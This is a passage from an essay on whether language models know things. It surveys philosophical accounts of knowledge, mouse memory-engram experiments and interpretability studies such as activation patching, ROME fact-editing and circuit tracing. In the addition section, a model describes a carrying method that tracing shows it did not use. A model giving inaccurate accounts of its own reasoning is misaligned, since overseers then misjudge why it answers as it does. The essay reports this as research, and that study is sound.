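All these accounts assume that we can tell whether a model believes anything. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024, *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*). On this view, a system can have beliefs without having a particular neuron or artificial unit for each one, and without being conscious or even intelligent.

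Lederman and Mahowald compare this with the idea that a language model is like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written without believing any of it. Models can write new sentences, but that doesn't refute the idea. A crude program could take "Shakespeare was born in 1564", swap the name for another from its data, and print "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, and its words and grammar come from sentences people wrote.

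Newly invented names are harder to explain as copying. Suppose a model writes a program that draws a new shape and gives the shape a made-up name. Nobody in the training data used that name for that shape, so the model can't have copied the connection. If the model intended to name the shape, the connection would be easy to explain. Lederman and Mahowald don't argue that interpretationism is true, but they conclude that if it is, there is evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

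People disagree about how much Dennett was claiming. Treating a chess program as if it wants to protect its queen is a good way to predict its next move. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes this strategy as purely practical, implying nothing about what the program is really like. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* notes that Dennett rejected that reading. He thought the strategy works because it picks out real patterns in behaviour that we would miss if we described only the physical parts.

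A low-level description matters less to interpretationists than on the other accounts, but it can still matter if it leads to a better explanation. Block's Blockhead talks as if it had Aunt Bertha's beliefs. Once we learn that programmers stored every reply in advance, the programmers' beliefs about Aunt Bertha explain the conversation better than any beliefs of the machine. An interpretationist can therefore deny that Blockhead believes anything, though some would hold that the pattern in its replies is enough for belief.

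Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs must have an inner structure made of parts that a thinker can recombine, so anyone who can think that Austin is south of Dallas can also think that Dallas is south of Austin. On his view, a system without this structure could behave as if it had beliefs and still lack them. Other philosophers also require features of human psychology, such as the discomfort people feel when evidence goes against their beliefs. Shevlin thinks that language models are unlikely to meet these psychological conditions, but that researchers are still investigating whether they meet Fodor's.

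### Knowledge as truth in every possible state

Computer scientists who study networks of machines use a definition that doesn't mention belief. *Reasoning About Knowledge*, a 1995 textbook by Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern and colleagues, sets it out in detail. Each agent has a local state, which is everything about its own condition at a moment. A global state consists of the local states of all the agents plus the state of their surroundings. The definition is then:

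An agent knows φ in global state s if and only if φ is true in every possible global state where the agent has the same local state as in s.

In other words, an agent knows whatever must be true given the state it is in. For example, a thermostat might switch the heating on below 20 degrees and off otherwise, in a room that can be at any of four temperatures.

| Global state | Room temperature | Thermostat's local state |
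|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 °C | On |
| 2 | 19 °C | On |
| 3 | 20 °C | Off |
| 4 | 21 °C | Off |

Suppose the room is at 18 degrees. The thermostat is on, which is compatible with states 1 and 2. The room is below 20 degrees in both, so the thermostat knows that the room is below 20 degrees. It doesn't know that the room is at 18 degrees, because that is false in state 2.

The definition is useful to engineers. A computer that has sent a file to another can safely delete its own copy only when it knows the file has arrived. So it must wait for a local state, such as having received an acknowledgement, that occurs only when the other computer has the file.

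This is far too broad as an account of ordinary knowledge. Austin is the capital of Texas in all four of the states above, so the thermostat counts as knowing that too. We could prevent this by adding states in which Dallas is the capital and the thermostat is unchanged. But 7 × 8 is 56 in every possible state, so the thermostat would still count as knowing that, along with the rest of arithmetic.

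The definition can also be too strict. If we add one possible state in which the switch is stuck on at 21 degrees, the thermostat no longer counts as knowing that the room is below 20, even when the room is at 18 and the thermostat is working perfectly.

Whether a language model knows the capital of Texas therefore depends on which possible states of the world we consider. Texas could move its capital tomorrow, and the model's weights would stay the same. If we count that possibility, the model doesn't know the capital today, but neither does anyone who wouldn't hear about the move right away. If we ignore it, the model may know. The definition doesn't specify which possibilities to include, so we have to make a judgement like the one Dretske needed about misprints.

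The definition also implies that agents know every logical consequence of what they know, a problem called logical omniscience. If an agent knows φ, then φ is true in every state compatible with the agent's local state. Any ψ that follows from φ is also true in all those states, so by the definition the agent knows ψ. Anyone who knows the rules of chess would therefore know whether White can force a win, but nobody knows this.

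One response is to treat the definition as describing the information an agent has, whether or not the agent can use it. Another is to add a requirement about mechanism. In the version that Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi called algorithmic knowledge, an agent must have a procedure that can work out the answer from its local state. The thermostat has no procedure for questions about Texas or multiplication, so it no longer counts as knowing the answers. A language model has a procedure that outputs answers to such questions, and researchers can investigate whether that procedure is a good one.

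### Platypuses and other consequences

Crispin Sartwell held that knowledge is just true belief, provided the belief fits into a coherent system. In Fierro and colleagues' version, a model that knows a statement must also believe everything that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it. No person meets that standard, and researchers could test only a sample of the consequences.

Their example of the problem is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. It answered that platypuses are mammals, that they have fur and lay eggs, and that mammals don't lay eggs. The answers about eggs imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so by Sartwell's definition the model didn't know that they are.

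The same model passed two other tests for knowledge. Fierro and colleagues credit it with a justified true belief because it correctly explained, step by step, why platypuses count as mammals. They also credit it with knowledge in a practical sense, taken from the philosopher J. L. Austin, which requires a belief to lead to relevant predictions that are usually true. The model's mistake about laying eggs mattered little on this test because mammals usually don't lay them.

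The contradiction is less clear than it seems, because someone who answers no to "Do mammals lay eggs?" may mean only that mammals in general don't, and may accept that the platypus is an exception. To show that the model is inconsistent, researchers would have to ask it whether *all* mammals are unable to lay eggs.

People also fail to connect their beliefs. Shevlin discusses Capgras delusion, in which patients insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative but don't connect this belief to the rest of what they think. Some philosophers place the delusion halfway between believing and imagining. Shevlin suggests that belief varies along several dimensions, such as how it responds to evidence and how widely someone uses it in reasoning. A language model's states could then count as more belief-like than a chess program's but less so than most human ones.

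### Newell's knowledge level and McCarthy's thermostat

In *The Knowledge Level* (1982), Allen Newell argued that knowledge belongs to its own level of description. Engineers can describe a computer as circuits or, at a higher level, as a program that manipulates symbols. Newell placed the knowledge level above the program, and it describes a system by its goals, possible actions and knowledge. His law for this level is that if an agent knows one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will choose that action. Knowledge is whatever we have to attribute to the agent for its behaviour to follow from this law.

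Suppose a navigation program takes a driver the long way round. We can explain this by saying that its goal is the fastest route and that it knows the bridge is closed. The explanation doesn't depend on how the program stores its map, and a different program could have the same knowledge. Similarly, we can predict a chatbot's answers to hundreds of differently worded questions about the capital of Texas by saying that it knows the capital and is trying to answer correctly. A full list of the multiplications the chatbot performs wouldn't make this explanation false.

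Newell admitted that knowledge-level descriptions often leave a system's behaviour undetermined. They also assume that an agent uses everything it knows, so a chatbot that answers "Austin" to one question and "Dallas" to a paraphrase of it has no stable knowledge-level description. We would have to look at the program to find out why the answers differ.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that it is sometimes correct to attribute beliefs, intentions and wants to machines much simpler than language models, if we do it conservatively. He also argued that we sometimes need to do this to express what we know about a machine's state. Someone who learns that a warehouse program "thinks the parcel has already left" may be able to correct it without knowing which bits in its memory are wrong.

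McCarthy's best-known example is a thermostat, which he said can believe that the room is too cold, too hot, or all right. He accepted that nobody needs to attribute beliefs to a thermostat to understand it. He included simple cases because the theory works better with them, just as mathematicians include zero and one among the numbers although people don't need to count when they have nothing or only one thing.

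This sets a low bar for belief, but the bar for other mental qualities can be higher. McCarthy proposed considering each mental quality separately, and noted that machines rarely have beliefs about their own beliefs. A program would need these to work out what it doesn't know and where to find it. The model that gave a time for Tokyo apparently lacked this ability, or at least didn't use it until the user objected. A critic might reasonably care more about that than about whether the word "belief" applies to a thermostat.

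### Shallow and deep concepts

The accounts differ on whether a language model knows the capital of Texas, and other findings about the mechanism could reverse their answers. The last row adds Goddu, Noë and Thompson's view that a model is a tool, which they defend without a general definition of knowledge.

| Account | What it requires | Verdict on "Austin" | A finding that could reverse the verdict |
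|---|---|---|---|
| Justified true belief | A true belief and a good reason for it | The model knows, if its training texts count as a reason | It was right only by luck |
| Reliabilism | A true belief from a process that is usually right | It probably knows | It used a shortcut that fails for most states |
| Virtue account | A true belief reached by aiming at the truth | Unclear | It was recalling the fact, or only guessing to please the user |
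| Dretske's account | A belief caused by information about the fact | It knows, if we ignore remote chances of error | It would have said "Austin" whatever the capital was |
| Interpretationism | Behaviour that belief explains well | It believes it, and so may know it | Something else explains its behaviour better |
| Truth in every compatible state | A local state that guarantees the fact | It depends on which states we count as possible | It could be in the same state if the fact were false |
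| Newell's knowledge level | Behaviour that follows from goals and knowledge | It knows | Small changes of wording change its answer |
| Tool view | An agent with tasks of its own | It doesn't know | It acts for itself, in the way animals do |

Shevlin distinguishes between shallow and deep mental concepts. A shallow concept applies to anything with the right abilities or behaviour, almost regardless of how it works inside, while a deep one applies only if the right mechanism is at work. He compares shallow concepts to "fly", which we use for birds, aeroplanes and rockets, and deep ones to "swim", which we don't use for submarines.

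Shevlin treats mental imagery as a deep concept. A few per cent of people report that they can't form pictures in their minds. They can still work out whether two drawings show the same object from different angles, though more slowly and, in some studies, more accurately than other people. We say they manage without mental images, not that they have images of another kind. Shevlin thinks nausea, pain and emotion are deep too, while belief and desire are fairly shallow. He doesn't say where knowing and understanding belong.

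There is a good case that "know" is shallow, in that we can apply it based on behavior without understanding the mechanism behind it. Long before anyone had heard of neurons, people said that dogs know where their food is and that babies know their mothers' voices. A teacher finds out whether a pupil knows the capital of Texas by asking her, and perhaps asking again in other words. If we met intelligent aliens, we would judge whether they knew the way to their own planet by how they behaved, without first studying their anatomy.

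On the other hand, we stop saying that someone knew an answer when we learn that they guessed it. A pupil who wrote "Austin" because she had just copied it from her neighbour, without reading the question, didn't know the answer either. This suggests that knowing takes more than giving the right answer. In such cases we ask where the answer came from and what procedure produced it, which are facts at what Marr called the algorithmic level. But it is hard to think of an ordinary case where we stop saying that someone knows a fact because of what they are made of. So whether we use the word "know" seems to depend much more on procedures than on materials.

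"Understand" seems to be a deeper concept. A student who has memorised a proof may know that the theorem is true without understanding why. We test for understanding with new cases to find out whether the student has grasped how the parts fit together, so a list of stored answers like Blockhead's would be the wrong kind of mechanism, however long the list. The concept is deeper still if understanding includes a conscious grasp of meaning. On an ability-based account, though, understanding is just the ability to cope with enough new cases, so the concept is shallow.

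The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought the question of whether a computer can think was no more interesting than the question of whether a submarine can swim. Shevlin largely agrees that such questions are about words when we want to find out what a system can do. But he points out that people who ask whether a chatbot understands them won't be satisfied with a technical report on its design. The word "know" also affects how far people rely on an answer. If we tell a patient that a chatbot knows which drugs are dangerous to combine, we give the patient a reason to act on what it says.

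### Who says that models know things

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people on whether language models know things now and whether they could in theory. About 53 of the respondents called themselves philosophers and 38 computer scientists.

| | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Models know things now | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
| Models could know things in theory | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

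The groups are small, so 11 per cent of the philosophers is about six people, and the models were those of 2024. Still, few respondents in either group rejected the idea that non-humans can know things. The virtue account was the most popular definition among philosophers, with 62 per cent agreeing. They most firmly rejected the view that knowledge is a basic state that we can't analyse into belief and other parts. That view comes from Timothy Williamson, though Fierro and colleagues presented it rather loosely. A third of the philosophers also thought that knowledge should be defined differently for humans and non-humans. Anyone who agrees can reject the parity reply's single standard, but has to explain what justifies the difference.

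Yildirim and Paul (2023) take a middle position in *From task structures to world models*. They grant language models "instrumental knowledge", which is the ability to perform a wide range of tasks well enough. They contrast it with "worldly" knowledge, which people have when they use a mental model that matches the structure of the things they are thinking about. For example, a person who knows that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball uses a mental model of how objects move. Translation between languages might need much less, since a program can learn how phrases in one language correspond to phrases in another without a model of the physical world.

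Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 the question about the ball and the box ten times, and it answered correctly every time. When they replaced "ball" and "box" with "sphere" and "cube", it was wrong eight times out of ten. They suggest that the model had compared how plausible the phrases sounded, which works for common phrases and fails for rare ones. This is one pair of questions put to a model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about current systems, but it shows how an ordinary test can separate two kinds of knowledge without examining the weights.

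Goddu and colleagues also object to the term "instrumental knowledge". Psychologists use it for what an animal learns by noticing the results of its own actions, as a rat does when it presses a lever and gets food. Predicting text involves no such intervention. This is a fair objection to the term, but using a different one would not change what the models can do.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever are far more willing to say that language models know things. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their thesis that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans", with knowledge, beliefs and desires. Cappelen and Dever start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT answered a question, rather than from the network or a theory of mind. They argue that something that answers questions ordinarily knows things, and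 that something that knows things ordinarily has beliefs. They also reply to the objection that a model can't know anything because it has no justification, arguing that models have evidence that justifies their beliefs.

The step from answering to knowing is the weakest in Cappelen and Dever's argument. A quiz contestant who guesses "Austin" has answered the question without knowing the answer. Cappelen and Dever can reply that a long record of good answers on many subjects is different from one guess, and most of the accounts above would support them. But a critic who thinks that models only produce sentences won't accept their starting observation that models answer questions.

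Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, deny that language models know or believe anything. They describe text generation as a random walk on a graph whose points are tokens and whose links carry the model's probabilities for the next token. They argue that nothing in this process stands for truth, since true and false continuations are drawn from the same distribution. In their view, a correct answer appears only when the probabilities happen to match the facts.

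The description is accurate, but it would also fit a person's speech, since her next word has a probability too. It leaves out how the probabilities arise. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could face 10⁵⁰⁰ different texts of 100 tokens, so it can't store a probability for each link in each context and has to compute the probabilities. The graph doesn't show whether that computation involves anything like a belief. Most of the training texts give "Austin" because it is true, so the model's answer doesn't match the facts by chance.

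Quattrociocchi and colleagues give other reasons that don't depend on the graph, including that models lack perception and can't monitor their own errors as people do. They also warn that users of these systems feel they know something without doing the work of judging it. Users face this danger whether or not the model knows anything, because someone who copies an expert's answer also skips that work.

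Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that connecting a model to a search engine makes it more convincing but doesn't make it know more. A reliabilist would disagree if the search made its answers right more often, just as someone who checks a forecast comes to know more about tomorrow's weather. Quattrociocchi and colleagues use a stricter standard, which requires the knower to have weighed the evidence. By that standard, people who were simply told the capital of Texas don't know it either.

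## How facts are stored and used in brains and in language models

On several accounts of knowledge, whether someone knows a fact depends partly on how they arrived at the right answer. Researchers can now study this inside mice and language models by finding stored information, changing it and seeing how that affects behaviour.

*Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) lists three kinds of evidence that certain cells hold a memory. Correlation means the cells are active when the animal forms or recalls the memory. Blockade means silencing the cells weakens the memory, so they are necessary for it. Mimicry means artificially activating the cells produces the behaviour that the memory would produce, so they are sufficient. By 2009 neuroscientists had the first two kinds for fear memories in mice, but they could not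 activate only the cells involved in one memory.

### Switching on a memory in mice

In *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall* (2012), Liu, Ramirez and colleagues triggered recall of a fear memory by stimulating its engram, the physical trace that a memory leaves in the brain. They looked for the engram in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where only a few per cent of the cells are active when an animal is in any one place.

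The researchers labelled the cells with a chain of genes. A gene called c-fos switches on in neurons that have just been active. In these mice, the switch for c-fos also makes the cell produce a protein that turns on another gene, which the researchers had delivered to the dentate gyrus with a virus. That gene codes for a channel that opens in blue light, so a flash of light through an implanted fibre makes the cell fire. Doxycycline, a drug in the mice's food, blocks the chain. By removing it from the food for a day or two, the researchers could choose when active cells would acquire the channel.

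The mice first spent time in one box with the light going on and off. They showed little sign of fear, hardly ever freezing. The researchers then stopped the drug and gave the mice foot shocks in a different box. After restarting the drug, they put the mice back in the first box, where they had never been shocked, and turned on the light.

| Cells that the light activated | Freezing while the light was on |
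|---|---|
| Active during the shocks, on one side of the brain | About 15% of the time |
| The same, but off the drug for one day before training instead of two | About 25% |
| Active during the shocks, on both sides of the brain | About 35% |
| Active in the same box, in mice that got no shocks | No increase |
| Active in a harmless box, in mice that got shocks elsewhere | No significant increase |

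A mouse that returns to a box where it got shocks typically freezes about 60 per cent of the time, so the light had a real but smaller effect. The groups were small, with 5 to 12 mice each. The mice in the last row had a fear memory but did not freeze when the light activated cells that belonged to a different place. So it mattered which cells fired, not just that some cells in the region did.

Liu and colleagues point out that they had shown that these cells were sufficient for recall, but not that they were necessary. The brain probably forms several traces of the same event, and one might support recall if another failed. A later review, *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, lists a study in which silencing the labelled cells during recall weakened the fear. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* found traces of one memory in several regions.

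### A memory of something that never happened

Science in the Classroom's *Implanting false memories* is an annotated copy of a 2013 study in which Ramirez, Liu and colleagues gave mice a false memory. They labelled the cells that were active while the mice explored a harmless box, A. The next day they put the mice in box B and shocked them while using light to reactivate the box A cells. When the mice returned to box A, they froze more than control mice did, although they had never been shocked there. They did not freeze unusually often in box C, so they had not just become more nervous in general. In another box, reactivating the box A cells with light made the mice freeze about 25 per cent of the time.

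The same procedure failed in CA1, a neighbouring part of the hippocampus. About 30 per cent of the active cells there were the same for two different boxes, compared with about 1 per cent in the dentate gyrus, so activating the CA1 cells may not have picked out one box. *Brain-wide mapping* reports that later researchers could reactivate memories in CA1 more effectively with slower flashes, so the earlier failure doesn't show that CA1 holds no traces.

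When mice recalled either the real shock or the false one, similar numbers of cells became active in the amygdala, a region involved in fear. Someone who saw this activity could not have told which memory was true without also knowing what had happened to the mouse.

Nobody concluded from these experiments that mice remember nothing and their cells merely fire. By the same reasoning, finding the mechanism for a fact in a language model shouldn't count against saying that the model knows it.

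### Locating a fact by activation patching

In a language model, researchers can record and change every number, so they don't need viruses or light. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for facts in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion learned numbers. One of their examples is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". Their method, now usually called activation patching, involves running the model three times.

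1. In the clean run, the researchers enter the sentence and save the vector for every token at every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they start with the same noise but replace one vector, at one token and one layer, with the saved one. If "Seattle" becomes more probable again, that vector carried information that helps to produce the answer.

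They repeat the third run for each token and layer to map where the information is. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), noise reduces the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring a vector raised the probability to 0.462, it would recover half of the loss ((0.462 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.5).

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 of those points, but only if it was the vector for the last token of the subject, which in "Space Needle" is the fragment "le". Meng and colleagues had expected vectors at the end of the sentence to matter, since that is where the model produces its prediction, but the effect at this earlier position surprised them.

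Most of the effect at the subject came from the layers' artificial units (6.6 points at their peak) rather than from attention (1.6 points). Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that the units in the middle layers add information about a subject to its vector, and that attention in later layers copies this information to the end of the sentence.

### Rewriting the fact

If the middle layers hold the association between the Space Needle and Seattle, changing the right weights there should change the model's answer. Meng and colleagues treated one table of weights in a layer as a memory that takes in a key vector and returns a value vector. Their editing method, ROME, has three steps.

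To find the key, they put short random texts in front of "Space Needle", run the model on each, and average the activity of the layer's units at the last token of the name. To find the new value, they search for an output vector that makes the model predict "Paris" without much changing how it continues "Space Needle is a". They then change the table so that the key gives the new value:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

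W is the table, k is the key and v is the new value, so v − Wk is the difference between the desired output and the current one. C records which keys tend to occur in a sample of Wikipedia text and helps keep the change from disturbing other facts.

A small invented example, leaving out C, shows how this works. Suppose the rows of the table are (3, 0) and (0, 3), the output (3, 0) leads to "Seattle", and (0, 3) leads to "Paris". The key for the Space Needle is (1, 0), which gives (3, 0). To get (0, 3) instead, we have to add (−3, 3), all of which the formula adds to the first column. The new rows are (0, 0) and (3, 3).

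| Subject | Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 0) | (3, 0), Seattle | (0, 3), Paris |
| Louvre | (0, 1) | (0, 3), Paris | (0, 3), Paris |
| Another Seattle landmark | (0.8, 0.6) | (2.4, 1.8), mostly Seattle | (0, 4.2), Paris |

The edit leaves the Louvre's location unchanged but wrongly changes the other landmark's location to Paris, because that landmark's key is similar to the Space Needle's. In a real model the vectors have thousands of entries, so there is more room to keep subjects apart, and C also helps separate them.

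Meng and colleagues tested for such mistakes with 7,500 false statements. They checked whether the false answer became more probable than the true one, whether this held when they reworded the prompt, and whether the true answer remained more probable for similar subjects.

| Method | False answer wins | It also wins after rewording | True answer wins for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
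| Ordinary further training | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| "Knowledge neurons" | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME's edits also changed what the model wrote beyond the edited fact. After the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. It gave astronomy as the field of Robert Millikan, another physicist, both before and after the edit.

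But the edits worked in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" did not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which needed a separate edit. Someone who came to believe the first statement would normally accept the second without being told. The edits therefore changed something narrower than an ordinary belief about where the Space Needle is.

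The edited model does exactly as many multiplications and additions as the original, but its output places the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. "It multiplies matrices" is true of both models, so it can't explain this difference. To explain it, we have to say what the changed weights do.

### Why a successful edit doesn't show where a fact was

An edit may work without replacing the fact in the place where the model stored it. Hase and colleagues tested this with 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion learned numbers. For each fact, they measured how much information activation patching found at a layer and how well ROME could edit the fact there.

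The patching results were almost unrelated to editing success. The correlation between them was slightly negative (−0.13) in layer 6, where this model is usually edited, and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the patching results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

Part of the reason is that ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation for patching to explain. But they found much the same with other editing methods whose success depended more on the layer, and when they tried to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. In these tests, the patching results explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variation.

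Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up information over many layers, so a strong change in one layer can override what other layers contribute, even if the information is normally stored elsewhere. Activation patching may still correctly identify where the information normally is, but a successful edit doesn't confirm that location, although many studies had used edits as confirmation. The results come from two fairly small models and short English prompts, so they may not hold for larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

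Jingcheng Niu and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* Earlier researchers had identified individual artificial units, called "knowledge neurons", as holding particular facts. As the table above shows, editing these units rarely worked in Meng and colleagues' test. Niu and colleagues found that the same methods could also pick out and alter grammatical patterns, such as the rule that "these" goes with a plural noun. Edits also often failed to carry over to reversed statements or synonyms. They conclude that the weights store complicated patterns that don't amount to knowledge.

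The grammatical result alone doesn't support that conclusion. Changes in synapses probably underlie both a person's grammar and her knowledge of geography, and we don't infer from this that she knows no geography. The failures with reversed statements and synonyms are better evidence, because they show that what the researchers altered is tied to particular wordings.

### From Dallas to Austin by way of Texas

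Editing shows that a model's answer depends on certain weights, but not how the model gets from a question to its answer. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in 2025, is an attempt to find those steps. It produced the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku described earlier.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues studied how a language model processed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The word "Dallas" activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that make the model name a capital city. Together, these features made "Austin" more probable.

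The researchers had drawn this graph using a substitute model built from features, which only approximates the original model, so they tested the graph by changing activity in the original. They suppressed the features for Texas and added features for another place, taken from a different prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento" for California, "Atlanta" for Georgia, "Victoria" for British Columbia, and "Constantinople" for the Byzantine Empire. The researchers had to add the new features more strongly for places that are not American states.

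The model could also have used matrix multiplication to carry out a different method. If it had stored only a link from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin", there would have been no Texas step to replace. If it had named the largest city in the state, replacing Texas with California would have led to Los Angeles.

The graph also contained a shortcut, a direct link from the Dallas features to those for saying "Austin". This might reflect how often the two cities appear together in text. So the right answer came partly from combining two facts and partly from something closer to association. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

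### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the same model adds two-digit numbers. For 36 + 59, it used two routes at once. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate is 88 to 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95.

The last-digit features were also active outside arithmetic problems, for example in lists of references where the model had to predict a year from a journal's volume number. This counts against the model having memorised each sum separately. There are 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers but only 100 pairs of last digits, so a table of last digits covers every case with far fewer entries.

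When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method that schools teach: add the 6 and the 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. They found no such procedure in the trace. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, while training had separately shaped the weights that do the adding.

The model can therefore add and state a correct rule for adding, but it doesn't use that rule to add. This matters for accounts of knowledge that require a justification, because if we treat the model's explanation as its reason for the answer, we will be wrong about why it gave that answer. The mismatch doesn't count against the claim that the model knows how to add, because people can also do things that they describe wrongly.

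### Whether an answer comes from memory or from the prompt

A pupil who reads "Austin" off the board doesn't show that she already knew the capital of Texas. Similarly, a model's answer may come from its weights or from the text in front of it. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, looked for a sign of this inside three models with 7 or 8 billion learned numbers. (In their title, "knowledge attribution" means identifying the source of an answer.)

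The researchers took passages from Wikipedia and first tested whether a model could name a person, place or thing from each passage without seeing the passage. It could do this about half the time. When the model could recall the name, they removed it from the passage and asked for it, so the model had to rely on its weights. When the model could not recall the name, they left it in, so the model had to rely on the passage.

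They saved the model's internal vectors while it answered, then trained a simple program, called a probe, to tell from these vectors which source the model was using. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best probes scored 0.96. Programs that saw only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording carried some information about the source, but much less than the vectors did. The difference between the two sources became clear from the middle layers onwards. The probes also worked on two other question sets, with an accuracy of 0.92 to 0.99.

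In Ramirez and colleagues' terms, this is evidence of correlation only, because a probe shows that the vectors contain information about the source but not that the model uses it. The names a model can recall also tend to belong to better-known things, so the probe may be detecting familiarity as well as the source. However, the probe also did well on an existing test in which the prompt contradicts what the model has stored.

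A model that used the wrong source had error rates up to 70 per cent higher. But using the right source did not guarantee a correct answer. For example, a model can correctly rely on its weights for the capital of Texas and still be wrong if training left the wrong answer there.

### Three levels of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use findings like these to argue that models can understand some things. They start from the idea, common among philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three levels of understanding by what a model connects.

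| Level | What the model connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual understanding | Different descriptions of the same thing | "San Francisco's most famous landmark" and a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge |
| State-of-the-world understanding | Concepts that are related as a matter of fact | Michael Jordan and being a basketball player |
| Principled understanding | Many facts that follow from one rule | The answers to many different sums |

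For the conceptual level, their main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active for mentions of the bridge in different languages and for pictures of it. Its strongest activations were all for the bridge itself, so it was not a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. When researchers held the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model stopped saying that it had no physical form and answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

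Beckmann and Queloz take this to show that the feature helps cause the model's output. That seems right, although activating the feature at ten times its normal maximum is far outside ordinary use. The mouse experiments raise a similar worry, since the light made many cells fire together in an artificial rhythm. In both cases the controls reduce the worry, because the effect depended on which cells or features the researchers activated.

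One objection is that a feature can respond to the bridge without being about it, just as a rash can be a sign of measles without being about measles. Beckmann and Queloz reply that training selects features for what they do. If training has given a feature the function of representing the bridge, then the feature misrepresents when it is active for something else, whereas a rash can't misrepresent anything. Whether this kind of selection is enough for meaning has long been disputed, for animals as well as machines.

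The Dallas trace fits the second level, since the model connected Dallas with Texas and Texas with Austin. For the third level, Beckmann and Queloz cite grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. After much more training, it suddenly starts to get new ones right. It usually becomes simpler inside at the same time, as if it had replaced a long list of answers with a rule.

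They don't claim that models always work at the highest level they have reached. Rules, stored facts and crude associations, such as the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, operate side by side in the same model, and any of them may produce a given answer. So a trace that shows understanding in one answer is weak evidence about the next, which limits how far users can trust a model that sometimes gets things right for good reasons.

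Findings like the Texas swap are good evidence against critics' claims about the mechanism, such as that a model only counts which words tend to follow which or that it works like Blockhead, at least for the cases that researchers have traced. None of this will persuade someone who thinks that understanding requires a conscious grasp of meaning.

### Why locating a fact does not by itself show knowledge

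Finding and editing a fact in a language model may show only that the fact is stored in a definite place and that answers depend on it. Both are also true of a fact in an atlas, yet the atlas doesn't know the capital of Texas. If someone crosses out "Austin" in the entry for Texas and writes "Dallas", people who consult the atlas will give the wrong answer until someone restores the entry.

Stored information can also be inaccessible to whoever has it. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* lists a study in which shining light on particular cells brought back memories that adult mice had formed in infancy and since forgotten. The mice still had the memory trace but could not use it before the experiment. If researchers found "Austin" in a model's weights but no ordinary question led the model to produce it, finding it there would be a poor reason to say that the model knew the answer.

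The stored information that researchers find may also be false. The mice had a memory trace of a shock in box A, though they were never shocked there, and an edited model stores the false claim that the Space Needle is in Paris in the same kind of weights that hold facts. So we have to check what is stored against the world before we can call it knowledge.

The circuit traces show a model combining two facts to answer a question about Dallas. An atlas can't combine its entries, so the comparison with an atlas is incomplete. A reliabilist could use such a trace to check whether the same process would work for other cities. But the trace would not change the minds of Goddu, Noë and Thompson, because how a model works out that the answer is Austin has no bearing on whether the model is only a tool.

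## Which similarities and differences between brains and language models bear on knowledge

Some people go further than the parity reply and claim that language models know things because they compute as brains do. This follows only if the two computations are alike in whatever respect gives people knowledge. The main evidence for a similarity between them comes from studies that predict people's brain activity from a language model's internal vectors.

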